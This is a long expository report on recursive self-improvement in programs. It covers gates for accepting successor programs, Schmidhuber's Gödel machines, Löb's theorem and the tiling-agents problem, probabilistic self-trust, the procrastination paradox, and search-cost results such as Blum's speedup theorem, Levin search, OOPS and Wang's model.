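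Recent events support Mahoney's warning about relying on past failures. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption, said that the number of steps needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no unknowns. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this lowered his confidence that P and NP differ from 97% to 95%. His confidence rose to 96% after both companies proved the corresponding statement about formulas built from addition and multiplication.

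A proof that P and NP differ still wouldn't provide the tests Mahoney wanted, because it would guarantee only that some cases are hard. His example was choosing numbers from a set so that they add up to 0. As far as anyone knows, this is hard in general, but it is easy for the set of numbers from 1 to n, which has no solution because every number is positive. A useful test needs a way to generate cases that are hard on average. Multiplying two large random primes seems to produce numbers that are hard to factor, although there is no proof, and RSA encryption relies on this. According to *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026), AI companies have told the US government about discoveries that affect the security of some encryption in use, but none has publicly announced a way to break RSA.

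Self-improvement does not require such proofs. If a successor finds a fast way to factor any number, factoring stops being a useful test, but the successor has clearly made progress. Mahoney's remaining difficulty is with abilities that are hard to check. He mentioned winning an election and making a hit film, which large groups of people judge, and asked how humanity could test for an intelligence greater than its own collective intelligence.

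### Chess against poker

So far this report has ranked programs by a single number. A general-purpose system has many abilities, and a change may improve some and harm others. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. His claim that no change is strictly an improvement goes too far, since deleting a pointless pause makes a program faster at everything. But trade-offs are common even in simple programs. For example, searching an alphabetical list by repeatedly halving it is far quicker on average than starting at the top, but slower for the first few names.

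One cautious policy is to accept a change only if no ability gets worse. This rejects most useful trade-offs, and it works badly when the measurements are noisy. Suppose a successor must pass separate tests of 100 abilities, each of which allows a measured drop of up to two standard deviations. A successor exactly as good as its parent at everything has only about a 10% chance of passing all 100 tests.

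Another policy is to accept a change if it improves more abilities than it harms. That sounds reasonable, but it can lead steadily downhill, as in this example with three games:

| Version | Chess | Poker | Bridge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 9 | 29 | 19 | 19 |
| 3 | 18 | 8 | 28 | 18 |
| 4 | 27 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Each version beats the previous one at two of the three games, so the gate accepts every change. Yet version 4 is worse than version 1 at all three. Unlike the chain with slow answers, this one needs no time limit, and all its measurements are exact. Comparing each new version with all the earlier ones, not just the latest, would have exposed the problem at version 3, which loses to version 1 at two games.

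A fixed average would have rejected the first change, and it can never lead back to an earlier version, because each accepted version must have a higher average than all those before it. But someone has to choose the weights. If a change raises the chess score from 60 to 70 and lowers the poker score from 60 to 52, the average rises from 60 to 61 when both games count equally, but falls to 58 when poker counts twice as much as chess. Further testing can't settle which weights are right, because that depends on what the program is for.

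## Changing only after a proof, and the limits of self-trust

Most practical gates run tests on a candidate, but a gate can instead require a mathematical proof that the candidate is better. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a self-improving program built around such a gate. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical statement can refer to itself. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its software, including the gate, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

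### The parts of the machine

The initial software has two parts, which share the computer's time. The solver interacts with the outside world by reading inputs, producing outputs and collecting rewards. Any ordinary learning program can be the solver. The proof searcher looks for rewrites of the software and for proofs that they are useful.

The searcher starts from six groups of axioms:

- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory;
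- what instructions and actions cost, and which inputs count as rewards;
- what the designer knows about the environment, possibly in the form of probabilities;
- the usual rules of arithmetic, probability and text handling;
- the initial contents of memory, including the text of the searcher itself;
- the utility function u, for example the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life.

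The software can include its own description for the same reason that a quine can print its own text.

The searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs, rather than going through all possible proofs in order of length, because a long proof may follow a simple pattern. A proof technique can add a line to a proof only by stating an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording what part of the machine's memory currently contains. The last of these lets the machine use its observations as evidence.

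A proof technique also writes a program called *switchprog*, which would carry out the rewrite. The search succeeds when the proof ends in a *target theorem*:

u(start switchprog at time t₁) > u(keep running the present software at time t₁).

The time t₁ lies slightly in the future, because the machine needs time to check the result and make the switch.

### One rewrite from start to finish

Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that earns its reward by pressing a lever repeatedly. Suppose, using made-up figures, that each press takes five steps and earns one point, and that the machine lives for ten million steps. The initial software alternates between five steps of pressing and five steps of proof search, so it earns a point every ten steps. A proof technique then writes a switchprog that would take 100 steps to replace all the software, including the searcher, with a loop that only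 presses the lever.

The proof must compare this rewrite with everything the present software might do instead, including finding a better rewrite later. Suppose the searcher's text implies that no other candidate could take over within 1,000 steps of t₁. In that time the present software would make 100 presses, while the new loop would make 180 in the 900 steps left after the replacement. From then on, no program can press faster than the new loop, since the hardware allows at most one press every five steps. Switching therefore stays at least 80 points ahead, whatever the searcher might have found.

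The proof technique completes this proof at step 1,000,000 and gives t₁ as 1,000,500. A checking routine confirms that the last line is a target theorem and that there is still time before t₁. The routine then changes a bit called the *switchbit* from 0 to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and hands control to switchprog. The machine earns about 1.8 million points in the rest of its lifetime, compared with 0.9 million if it had never changed.

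This machine has made itself stupid, and Schmidhuber accepts that this is the best policy in "certain uninteresting environments". In other environments, he expects a machine to keep its searcher and speed up parts of it, or to change how it divides its time between searching and acting. It may also replace its utility function, but only if the change is an improvement by the old function's measure.

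Schmidhuber also expects small rewrites to be easier to justify than complete ones. He imagines an agent that has an empty fridge at 8 pm and knows the shops close at 8.30. The agent can prove that it should set off now and work out the details of the route later. For this example, he relaxes the target theorem so that a rewrite only has to be at least as good as carrying on.

### What the optimality theorem covers

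Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem assumes that the utility function is formally defined and that the axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction. Under these assumptions, if the machine proves a target theorem, switching immediately has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another switchprog later.

The target theorem compares the candidate with the present program, which includes the searcher, so the value of keeping the present program includes the value of whatever the searcher would find. Suppose that the first candidate in the lever example deletes the searcher and presses once every eight steps, and that the searcher would soon have found the five-step loop. Switching would earn about 1.1 million points and waiting about 1.8 million. The target theorem for the eight-step loop is then false, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it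 and will not switch to that loop.

For the same reason, the machine needs no separate procedure for improving its improver. The utility of a rewrite already includes its effect on all later rewrites. Zhang and colleagues claim that their self-simulating program is equivalent to a Gödel machine in a sense that makes the optimality theorem apply to it too.

"Globally optimal" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. If the searcher would need longer than the machine's lifetime to find the five-step loop, the eight-step loop may well be the right choice. The optimality theorem also holds for a machine that never proves a target theorem, and so keeps its initial solver and wastes the time it spends searching.

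Consistent axioms are also not enough to guarantee that a proved improvement is real, because the theorem must be true as well. Suppose the axioms state that each press of a lever earns a point, when it actually earns nothing. They need not contradict one another, but they would lead the machine to spend the rest of its lifetime pressing a useless lever.

### The price of demanding proof

True axioms are hard to provide for a physical machine, because hardware sometimes fails and nobody knows exactly how the environment will respond. Schmidhuber uses probabilities, so the machine has to prove only that a rewrite raises its expected reward. This is reasonable, but someone still has to choose the initial probabilities, and bad ones can be consistent, just as the false axiom about the lever was.

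A proof may also exist but take too long to find. The searcher gives each proof technique a share of its time that shrinks exponentially with the technique's length. If the language has ten instructions and the right technique uses 20 of them, its share is 10⁻²⁰. Even if the technique needs only a million steps, the search takes about 10²⁶ steps, or three billion years at a billion steps a second. A Gödel machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, but the slow searcher has to find the proof that justifies the first replacement. Schmidhuber therefore ends by asking which useful theorems a designer should supply at the start.

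Other improvements have no proof. Moser and colleagues show that any gate that relies on a fixed, sound proof system misses infinitely many true improvements. In their argument, they score a program 1 if it eventually prints 1 and 0 otherwise. If a program q prints 1 immediately, it improves on the current program p exactly when p never prints 1.

The proof system cannot prove every such improvement. If it could, we could find out whether any given program p ever prints 1 by running p while listing all possible proofs. Eventually, either p would print 1 or a proof that q improves on p would appear. But no method can settle this question for every program, for the same reason that none can solve the halting problem. The system must fail to prove infinitely many true improvements, because if it missed only finitely many, we could add those cases to the method as a list of exceptions, and it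 would then work for every program.

In these cases, the unprovable fact is that the current program fails. If p simply prints 0, running a better candidate is enough to prove that the candidate is better. With other goals, the unprovable fact may concern the candidate. Suppose the goal is to run forever without crashing, and p crashes at once. Every program that never crashes is then an improvement on p, but the system cannot prove this for infinitely many of them.

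One missed program gives infinitely many others, because we can keep adding instructions that do nothing. So we can't infer from the word "infinitely" how often this happens in practice.

Schmidhuber accepts that his Gödel machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and writes in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009) that "even ultimate cognition has limits of the Gödelian kind". This doesn't worry him, because he thinks people cannot do much without a proof either. That goes too far, since an engineer can reasonably decide to use a program after running it for a month and finding no faults. A Gödel machine could do something similar by recording test results and proving that, given those results, switching to the new code has a higher expected utility. Its guarantee would then depend on how well its probabilities describe the world.

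### Löb's theorem

A machine that keeps its searcher will make further rewrites whenever it proves them useful. Estimating the value of those future rewrites would be easier with a guarantee that whatever the machine proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that severely limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.

Let S be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □P mean "S proves P". The statement □P → P means "if S proves P, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, S can prove □P → P only if S can prove P.

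The derivation uses a sentence L that refers to itself, much as a quine does. L is equivalent to "if S proves L, then P", written □L → P. Suppose that S proves □P → P.

1. If S proves L, it also proves □L → P, because the two are equivalent.
2. If S proves L, it also proves □L, because checking a proof is a finite calculation that S can reproduce.
3. So if S proves L, it can combine these two results to prove P. S can carry out this reasoning itself, and therefore proves □L → □P.
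4. By assumption S proves □P → P, so it also proves □L → P.
5. This last statement is equivalent to L. So S proves L and, by step 2, □L.
6. From □L and □L → P, S proves P.

Take P to be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □P → P amounts to "S never proves 0 = 1", which means that S is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if S proves this, it also proves 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Confidence in S has to come from somewhere other than a proof in S, but this gives us no reason to doubt S.

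### An agent cannot approve its own copy

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff study what this means for programs that build their successors. A *tiling* agent approves building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that, in a purely logical setting, an agent trusts its successors if it can prove that their conclusions will be true.

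Imagine a program that controls the valves in a factory. It opens a valve only after proving in S that doing so is safe. It is considering whether to hand over to a faster program that follows the same rule, and its argument would be:

1. The successor opens a valve only if S proves that this is safe.
2. If S proves that opening a valve is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every valve the successor opens will be safe to open.

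The first line follows from the successor's code. The second is □P → P, where P is "opening this valve is safe". By Löb's theorem, S can prove this for a particular valve at a particular moment only if S can already prove that opening the valve then is safe. The parent would have to work through the successor's decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that thinks faster or further ahead. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

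Moser and colleagues show that an agent must miss some improvements, though these may be rare or peculiar. The Löbian obstacle is a different limit, which arises even when the successor is an exact copy of the agent.

It also makes the proof in one of Schmidhuber's examples harder than he suggests. He says it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But a faster searcher helps mainly by making later rewrites come sooner, which is useful only if those rewrites are good. The machine's only evidence for that is that it will have proved them good. The lever example avoids this difficulty because the new loop makes no further rewrites, and the hardware limits how well any alternative could do.

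Restricting the agent to short proofs does not easily solve the problem. S can prove that its proofs up to any fixed length are reliable by checking them all, but the number of proofs grows exponentially with the length. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length rules out a general shortcut.

### Weaker successors and outside gates

An agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let S₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let S₁ be S₀ with the added assumption that everything S₀ proves is true, let S₂ be S₁ with the same assumption about S₁, and so on. An agent that uses S₃ can approve a successor that uses S₂, which can approve one that uses S₁, which can approve one that uses S₀. The agent that uses S₀ has no weaker system in the list for its successor to use.

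The designer could start a million levels up, which would be enough for a program that replaces itself once a day to run for more than 2,700 years. But if the agent has to justify relying on its own later decisions in the same way, each decision uses up a level, and an agent making a billion decisions a second would run out in a thousandth of a second. The method also doesn't allow any agent in the chain to approve a successor whose axioms are as strong as its own or stronger.

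The chain also cannot simply continue downwards forever, because no computer program can list an endless series of consistent theories, each of which proves the next consistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to continue the tiling pattern by weakening what each theory asserts about the next, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

For some purposes, a designer can avoid the problem by leaving people to decide whether to trust S. Suppose a fixed gate outside the system accepts a program only with a proof in S that the program will follow a certain safety rule until it hands over to another program the gate has accepted. Each proof is about a single program and doesn't have to establish that S is reliable. A person who believes S is reliable can then conclude that the whole chain of programs follows the rule, however long it gets.

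This works for a rule that people can check against each version's code, such as never writing outside a certain folder. It doesn't provide a target theorem for the Gödel machine, which has to compare the total utility of whole futures, including all later rewrites.

### Using probabilities instead of certainty

Another approach is to give up certainty. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, describes a system that assigns a probability to every sentence in its language, including sentences about its own probabilities. If a sentence's probability lies strictly between two numbers a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

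To see how this avoids a contradiction, take a sentence G that means "G has a probability below 0.5".

- If its probability were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of G. The probability would then be 1.
- If its probability were above 0.5, the system would be certain of that, and so certain that G is false. The probability would then be 0.

Both cases are impossible, so the probability must be exactly 0.5. This causes no contradiction, because the system can approximate its own probabilities to any precision but need not have their exact values.

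Christiano and his co-authors proved that such an assignment of probabilities exists, but no computer can calculate it in practice. In the same year, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with this observation but notes that he didn't show that agents that reason this way would approve their successors.

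### The procrastination paradox

Trusting one's successors completely can also lead to failure. Imagine an endless line of agents, each of which may press a button when its turn comes. They all want someone to press it eventually, and it does not matter when. The first agent reasons that the second will either press the button or be sure that a later agent will. Because the first agent trusts the second, it concludes that the goal will be achieved even if it does nothing, so it does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

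*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an exact version of the paradox. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Each agent must press the button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will press it. Otherwise, the agent may choose whether to press it.

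Suppose that for every agent, the oracle gives a probability of 1 that this agent or a later one will press the button. Then no agent has to press it, and the answers remain consistent even if none does. Each answer is right if the answer about the next agent is right, and this chain never ends. Christiano's probabilistic logic fails in a similar way.

A commenter on the post identifies the faulty step. Each agent justifies leaving the button to the next agent, but nothing guarantees that any agent ever presses it. If the line of agents is finite, or each agent must choose its successor from a countdown that ends, one of them has to press the button.

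The post also mentions another repair, in which actions make less difference to the result the further in the future they happen. For example, if pressing the button after n turns is worth 0.9ⁿ, the first agent gets 1 by pressing it immediately and at most 0.9 by waiting, so it presses immediately.

Some people in the discussion doubted that the paradox matters, because it needs an infinite future. The reply was that people can see at once that somebody has to press the button, even in the infinite case, so the formal systems miss some part of human reasoning. The doubters are right that a real deadline removes the paradox. But the paradox still shows that a scheme for trusting successors can be consistent and yet give wrong answers, so a proof of consistency is not enough to justify using one.

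### Trusting a successor one cannot predict

A parent program would gain little from a cleverer successor if it could predict everything that successor would do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require a theory of tiling to cover successors whose decisions the parent cannot predict, though this requirement doesn't show how to construct such a theory. Researchers call reasoning about such successors *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who held that authors cannot work out what characters much cleverer than themselves would do.

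Demski and colleagues try to meet the standard for agents that maximise expected utility. They begin with an agent that chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation. If only its behaviour affects the outcome, the agent has no reason to modify itself, because it could have chosen the new behaviour directly. They find this result unsatisfying because no realistic agent can plan its whole life in one calculation.

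Their main theorem is about an agent that chooses one action at a time. The agent doesn't know what it will do later, but it knows the rule it will use to decide. Under five assumptions, no self-modification looks strictly better to it than the best alternative.

Some of the assumptions are strong. For instance, each modification can change the agent's response in only one situation. The agent must also either correctly estimate or overestimate how good its later choice will be, before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

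The theorem is about an agent keeping its way of making decisions. It also assumes that making a modification is worth exactly as much as already behaving in the modified way, which leaves out any benefit from a faster program. So it helps explain how an agent's goals and decision rule might remain stable, but it doesn't show that the agent could safely become more capable.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes the assumption about later choices. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most some amount, such as 0.02, then no self-modification looks better than its best alternative by more than that amount. To guarantee stability, however, the error must shrink to zero as the agent learns, uniformly across all the situations that a modification could affect.

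A more realistic agent must also cope with unfinished calculations. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, it might assign a 10% probability to the trillionth digit of pi being 7. The method treats probabilities as prices for bets and adjusts them so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner that uses it also forms reasonable beliefs about its own later beliefs.

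Demski and colleagues build on this method but list several gaps. The reasoner's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, which is a problem for agents that plan using their initial beliefs. The reasoner also assigns probabilities to only a finite set of statements at any moment, and a statement listing all of those probabilities is far too long to be in the set. Demski and colleagues sketch some repairs, which they conjecture would lead to "more realistic (if still woefully unrealistic)" results.

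### Does the obstacle affect systems that only run tests?

Zhang and colleagues observe that builders of current self-improving systems have replaced proof with statistical tests, even in some systems named after the Gödel machine. Löb's theorem doesn't directly constrain such a system. A program that tests its successor on 1,000 tasks, and keeps it if it solves more of them than the program did, never has to prove that everything S proves is true. People routinely rely on their own future judgement without such a proof. On this view, the obstacle arises from demanding certainty, and a system that accepts good evidence can ignore it.

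The opposing view is that testing does not solve the underlying problem, because a successor that will choose further successors has to judge candidates that do not exist yet, and its parent cannot test those judgements in advance. Demski and colleagues also point out that an agent cannot fully learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because some of the consequences are always still to come.

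Long chains of changes also require very reliable judgements. Suppose a system will make a billion changes to itself, and its designer wants a 99% chance that none does serious harm. If the risks are equal and independent, each change may carry a risk of only about one in 100 billion. Establishing such a low risk with 95% confidence by testing alone would require about 300 billion trials without a failure. Some supporters of the formal approach have concluded that only proofs can provide the necessary confidence.

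That conclusion assumes that a single bad change is fatal. A system that keeps its earlier versions can tolerate many mistakes by going back to a version that worked. This protection fails if a change damages the part of the system that detects mistakes, so that part needs to stay outside the successor's control or meet a stricter standard than the rest.

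## What it costs to find a better program

A gate only tests the candidate programs it receives. Someone or something must first find an improvement, if one exists, and finding it often takes far more computing time than checking it.

### Tasks with a proven floor

For some tasks, mathematicians have proved that every program needs at least a certain number of steps. A recent example concerns multiplying matrices, here square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two n × n tables uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the result, or n³ in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be tables, so the same method can be used again to multiply them. Each doubling of n then multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight, for a total of about n^2.81 operations.

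The *exponent of matrix multiplication* is the smallest power of n that such methods can approach. It can't be below 2, because the result has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Zhou (2026) recounts in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* that the best known method had an exponent of 2.371 until OpenAI reached 2.258 in September 2026 and 9/4, or 2.25, in October. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so no method can lower it.

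According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, any method for multiplying two n-by-n tables needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For tables with 10,000 rows, the schoolbook method uses a trillion multiplications and the minimum is 500 million, so a chain of successors can reduce the count by a factor of at most 2,000, however intelligent its members become.

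This floor applies to programs that only do arithmetic on the entries and work for all tables. A program for tables that are mostly zeros can do less work. The floor also does not limit what a successor gains from faster hardware or better use of memory.

Floors are hard to prove because the proof has to rule out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of. OpenAI's proof starts from the assumption that some method beats 9/4 by a fixed margin. Applying that method repeatedly would shrink a certain kind of network below the minimum size set by another theorem. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected proving any floor above 2 to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ. OpenAI also proved a floor for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method from the 1960s takes about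 N log N steps for N measurements, and the minimum is roughly N times the square root of log N. For a million measurements, log N is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the possible saving is roughly a factor of four or five, ignoring constant factors.

We can know that a better program exists without having it. OpenAI's October proof showed that matrix multiplication methods with exponents close to 9/4 exist but did not construct them. Rafael Pass constructed them the same month in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), using recursive methods like Strassen's whose exponents come as close to 9/4 as one likes. A sequence of these methods could have exponents 2.26, 2.251, 2.2501 and so on. Each method is faster than the one before on large enough matrices, so the improvement never ends, but the exponent never falls below 2.25.

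### Tasks with no best program

Other tasks have no best program. In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that there is a task with yes-or-no answers for which every program can be replaced by one that is much faster on all inputs from some point on. For example, the faster program may need only the logarithm of the original's running time, or about 20 steps instead of a million. That program can be replaced by a faster one in turn, and so on forever. This result, known as Blum's speedup theorem, shows that there is such a task for any saving that a program can calculate.

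We construct such a task by numbering all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and going through the inputs in order. On input n, programs 0 to n each get a time budget. Program 0 gets an enormous budget, and each later program gets a far smaller one than the program before it. Among the programs not yet eliminated, we take the lowest-numbered one that answers within its budget, define the correct answer for n as the opposite of its answer, and eliminate it. If none of them answers in time, the correct answer is "no".

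A program that always answers correctly can never drop out, so it must exceed its budget on all but a few inputs. Every correct program is therefore slow. Computing the answers from the definition also requires running the early programs, which have the largest budgets. But the first hundred programs drop out at most once each, so they affect at most a hundred answers. A program that stores those cases doesn't have to run the first hundred programs, so it is much faster on large inputs. A program that stores the cases for the first thousand is faster still. No finite list covers every program, so there is always a faster program.

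The list is hard to compile because running the first hundred programs shows which have dropped out so far, but not whether another will drop out later. *On effective procedures for speeding up algorithms* (Blum, 1971) showed that no mechanical procedure can turn every program for such a task into a significantly faster one. A self-improving system could still guess that its present list is complete. If the guess is right, the system gets a much faster successor, and if it is wrong, the successor makes a mistake on some later input. After at most a hundred corrections the list would be complete, but the system might never be able to verify this.

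So a chain of programs can have unlimited room to improve but no reliable way to do so. But Blum devised the task for this purpose, and the savings may start only at inputs too large to matter in practice.

### Trying every program

When answers are easy to check, one can find a program that produces a right answer by trying every program. Some programs never stop, so the search can't wait for each to finish before starting the next. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) describes a solution that Leonid Levin published in 1973. The search proceeds in rounds, each with a time limit T. In each round, a program L bits long gets T/2^L steps to run and have its answer checked. If no program solves the problem, T doubles and the next round starts. The steps in a round add up to no more than T as long as no program's text is the beginning of another's.

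Suppose a three-bit program solves the problem in five steps. It gets only four steps when the limit is 32, so it fails, but it gets eight when the limit is 64, and the search succeeds. All the rounds together take at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 steps.

A program 30 bits long gets one of every 2³⁰ steps, or about one in a billion, so the search takes about a billion times as long as running the program. The table shows the search time for a program that needs 1,000 steps, on a computer that takes a billion steps a second.

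| Length of the program | Cost factor | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 1,000 | a thousandth of a second |
| 20 bits | about a million | 1 second |
| 30 bits | about a billion | 18 minutes |
| 40 bits | about a trillion | 13 days |
| 50 bits | about 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| 64 bits | about 2 × 10¹⁹ | 580,000 years |

The true time can be up to four times longer, because the last limit may be twice as high as needed and the earlier rounds together take nearly as long as the last. The 64 bits in the last row are the length of `print(7)` in Python. A more compact language would need fewer.

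The slowdown factor depends on the length of the program, not on the size of the problem. Levin's search is therefore at most a constant factor slower than any program that solves the same problems, including the fastest. Endless speedups like Blum's can't occur on tasks whose answers are quick to check, because no program for such a task can be faster than Levin's search by more than a constant factor.

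Self-improvement could still help in practice, even though a short program from 1973 is already optimal up to a constant factor, because that factor can be enormous. Schmidhuber quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite." Marcus Hutter later reduced the factor to less than five with a method that also searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast. The proof search adds running time that does not grow with the size of the problem but may be astronomically large.

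A better way to shorten the search is to guess more accurately which program is right. The shares can follow any set of probabilities, not just one based on length. If a source of proposals gives the right program a probability of one in 1,000, the factor falls to about 1,000, however long the program is. Builders of current systems use language models as the source of proposals.

### Searching for a better search

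Levin's search starts from scratch for each problem. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, works through a series of problems and stores every program that solves one. Later programs can run a stored program, or copy it and edit the copy. OOPS spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful program and the other half on fresh ones, so if the old solutions are useless, the search takes only about twice as long as it would from scratch.

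Reusing old solutions can greatly shorten the search. Suppose a new solution is 40 bits long and 30 of those bits repeat an old solution. If five bits are enough to call the old solution from storage, the new program shrinks to 15 bits, and the number of candidate programs falls from about a trillion to about 33,000.

A program in OOPS can also change the probabilities of the instructions that may follow it. It then works as a new search procedure for the rest of its own text, and OOPS searches for such procedures the same way it searches for solutions.

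Schmidhuber tested OOPS on 60 problems in a row. In the first 30, the program had to print k ones followed by k twos, for k from 1 to 30. OOPS found a program that works for every k in about a third of a day on a personal computer. The other 30 were Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 30 discs, for which the shortest solution has more than a billion moves. OOPS found a general solution within a few more days. It reused its earlier work to find an opening piece of program that changed the probabilities for the rest of the program, which made the search about 1,000 times faster, equivalent in Levin's terms to having ten fewer bits to guess.

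Here a program did find a better way to find programs, but its designer helped considerably. Both groups of problems have recursive solutions, and Schmidhuber gave OOPS the easier group first to teach it about recursion. He also gave it a language with ready-made instructions for recursion and for changing the probabilities. The experiment didn't measure how much OOPS would gain from a series of problems that nobody had arranged.

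MacFie (2016), in *Analysis of Algorithms and Partial Algorithms*, replaces guessing with proof by using a theorem prover to search for a better one. His procedure builds the new prover bit by bit, using the current one at each step to determine which continuation leads to a score above some threshold. Proofs that take longer to find count for less in the score. Searches with many thresholds run in parallel, and later searches use the provers that earlier ones found. If the first prover is correct and some prover can be proved to score above a given level, then the scores are at least that high in the limit.

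An individual step can still produce a worse prover than the last. A search with a threshold of 0.3 might find a prover that scores 0.6, and the next search, with a threshold of 0.4, might find one that scores 0.45. MacFie points out that checking whether a particular prover improves on the last takes extra work. His theorem also sets no limit on how long it takes to find improvements.

A speedup may even apply to itself. In *Simultaneous Bounds on Time and Space*, Buss and Regan consider a modest general speedup that would turn any computation of about n log n steps in n cells of memory into one of about n steps, using at most a fixed multiple of the memory. Applying it repeatedly to its own computations would solve every problem that needs n bits of memory in about 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2ⁿ. For n = 60, at a billion steps a second, that is about a second instead of more than 36 years.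 Buss and Regan do not show that the initial speedup exists.

### Wang's model

Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, asks how many attempts a chain of programs needs to reach the best one. His model has a finite set of programs, each represented only by a list of probabilities for which program it will write next. Programs are ranked by score, and lower is better. The current program writes a candidate. If the candidate has a lower score, it takes over. Otherwise, the current program tries again.

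Wang wants the score to measure how good a program is at leading to better ones, so he uses the expected number of steps from that program to the best one, counting each candidate as one step. That number depends on which candidates the system accepts, which in turn depends on the scores. Wang avoids this circularity by fixing the scores one at a time, starting from the best program.

His example has four programs, of which program 1 is the best.

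| Current program | Writes 1 | Writes 2 | Writes 3 | Writes 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 4/3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 8/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 | about 3.06 |

Program 1 has a score of 0. At first, the others may hand over only to program 1. Program 2 writes it with probability 0.75, so it needs 1/0.75 = 4/3 steps on average. Program 3 needs 1/0.25 = 4 steps, and program 4 never writes program 1. Of these three, program 2 needs the fewest steps, so its score is 4/3.

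Programs 3 and 4 may now hand over to program 2 as well. Let E be the expected number of steps from program 3. It takes one step, after which it has a 0.25 chance of being finished, a 0.25 chance of needing another 4/3 steps from program 2, and a 0.5 chance of being back where it started:

E = 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4/3 + 0.5 × E,

which gives E = 8/3. Program 4 takes 1/0.58 ≈ 1.72 steps on average to write program 2, which then needs 4/3 more, or about 3.06 in total. Program 3 has the lower figure, so its score is 8/3. Program 4 never writes program 3, so its own score stays at about 3.06.

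The score counts progress made through intermediate programs. If program 4 wrote program 2 with probability 0.9, it would need about 2.44 steps and would rank above program 3, even though it can't write the best program directly. A test that measured only direct success would wrongly rank program 3 higher.

### What the simulation shows

Wang then simulated sets of programs, doubling the size from 2 up to 2²⁰ (about a million), with ten random sets of each size. The starting program wrote every program with equal probability. Each of the others could write only a random selection of between 10 and 100 programs, with random probabilities. The expected number of steps from the starting program to the best one grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling added a roughly constant number of steps. A straight line fitted against the logarithm accounted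 for 98.3% of the variation. In a separate test with 2²⁰ programs, all 100 runs reached the best one. Finding it by drawing programs at random would take about a million attempts on average.

The result depends on how Wang connected the programs. On average, each can write about 55 others, so about 55 programs can write the best one directly. About 3,000 can write one of those 55, about 166,000 can write one of those 3,000, and nearly every program in the set can write one of those 166,000. Almost every program is therefore about four hand-overs away from the best. Random networks generally have such short paths, and the length of the paths grows with the logarithm of the network's size.

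Other networks give different results. If the programs form a line and each can write only the next, the best of 2²⁰ programs is about a million steps from the far end, under the same rules and with a perfect score. The simulation can't show whether real programs are connected more like the random network or the line.

The larger assumption is that the score is already available. Computing it requires knowing which program is best and the probabilities of every program in the set. Wang acknowledges that this takes longer than finding the best program by trying them all. For 2²⁰ programs with about 55 possible successors each, his method takes on the order of 80 million operations, compared with about a million trials. The few steps in the simulation don't include this work.

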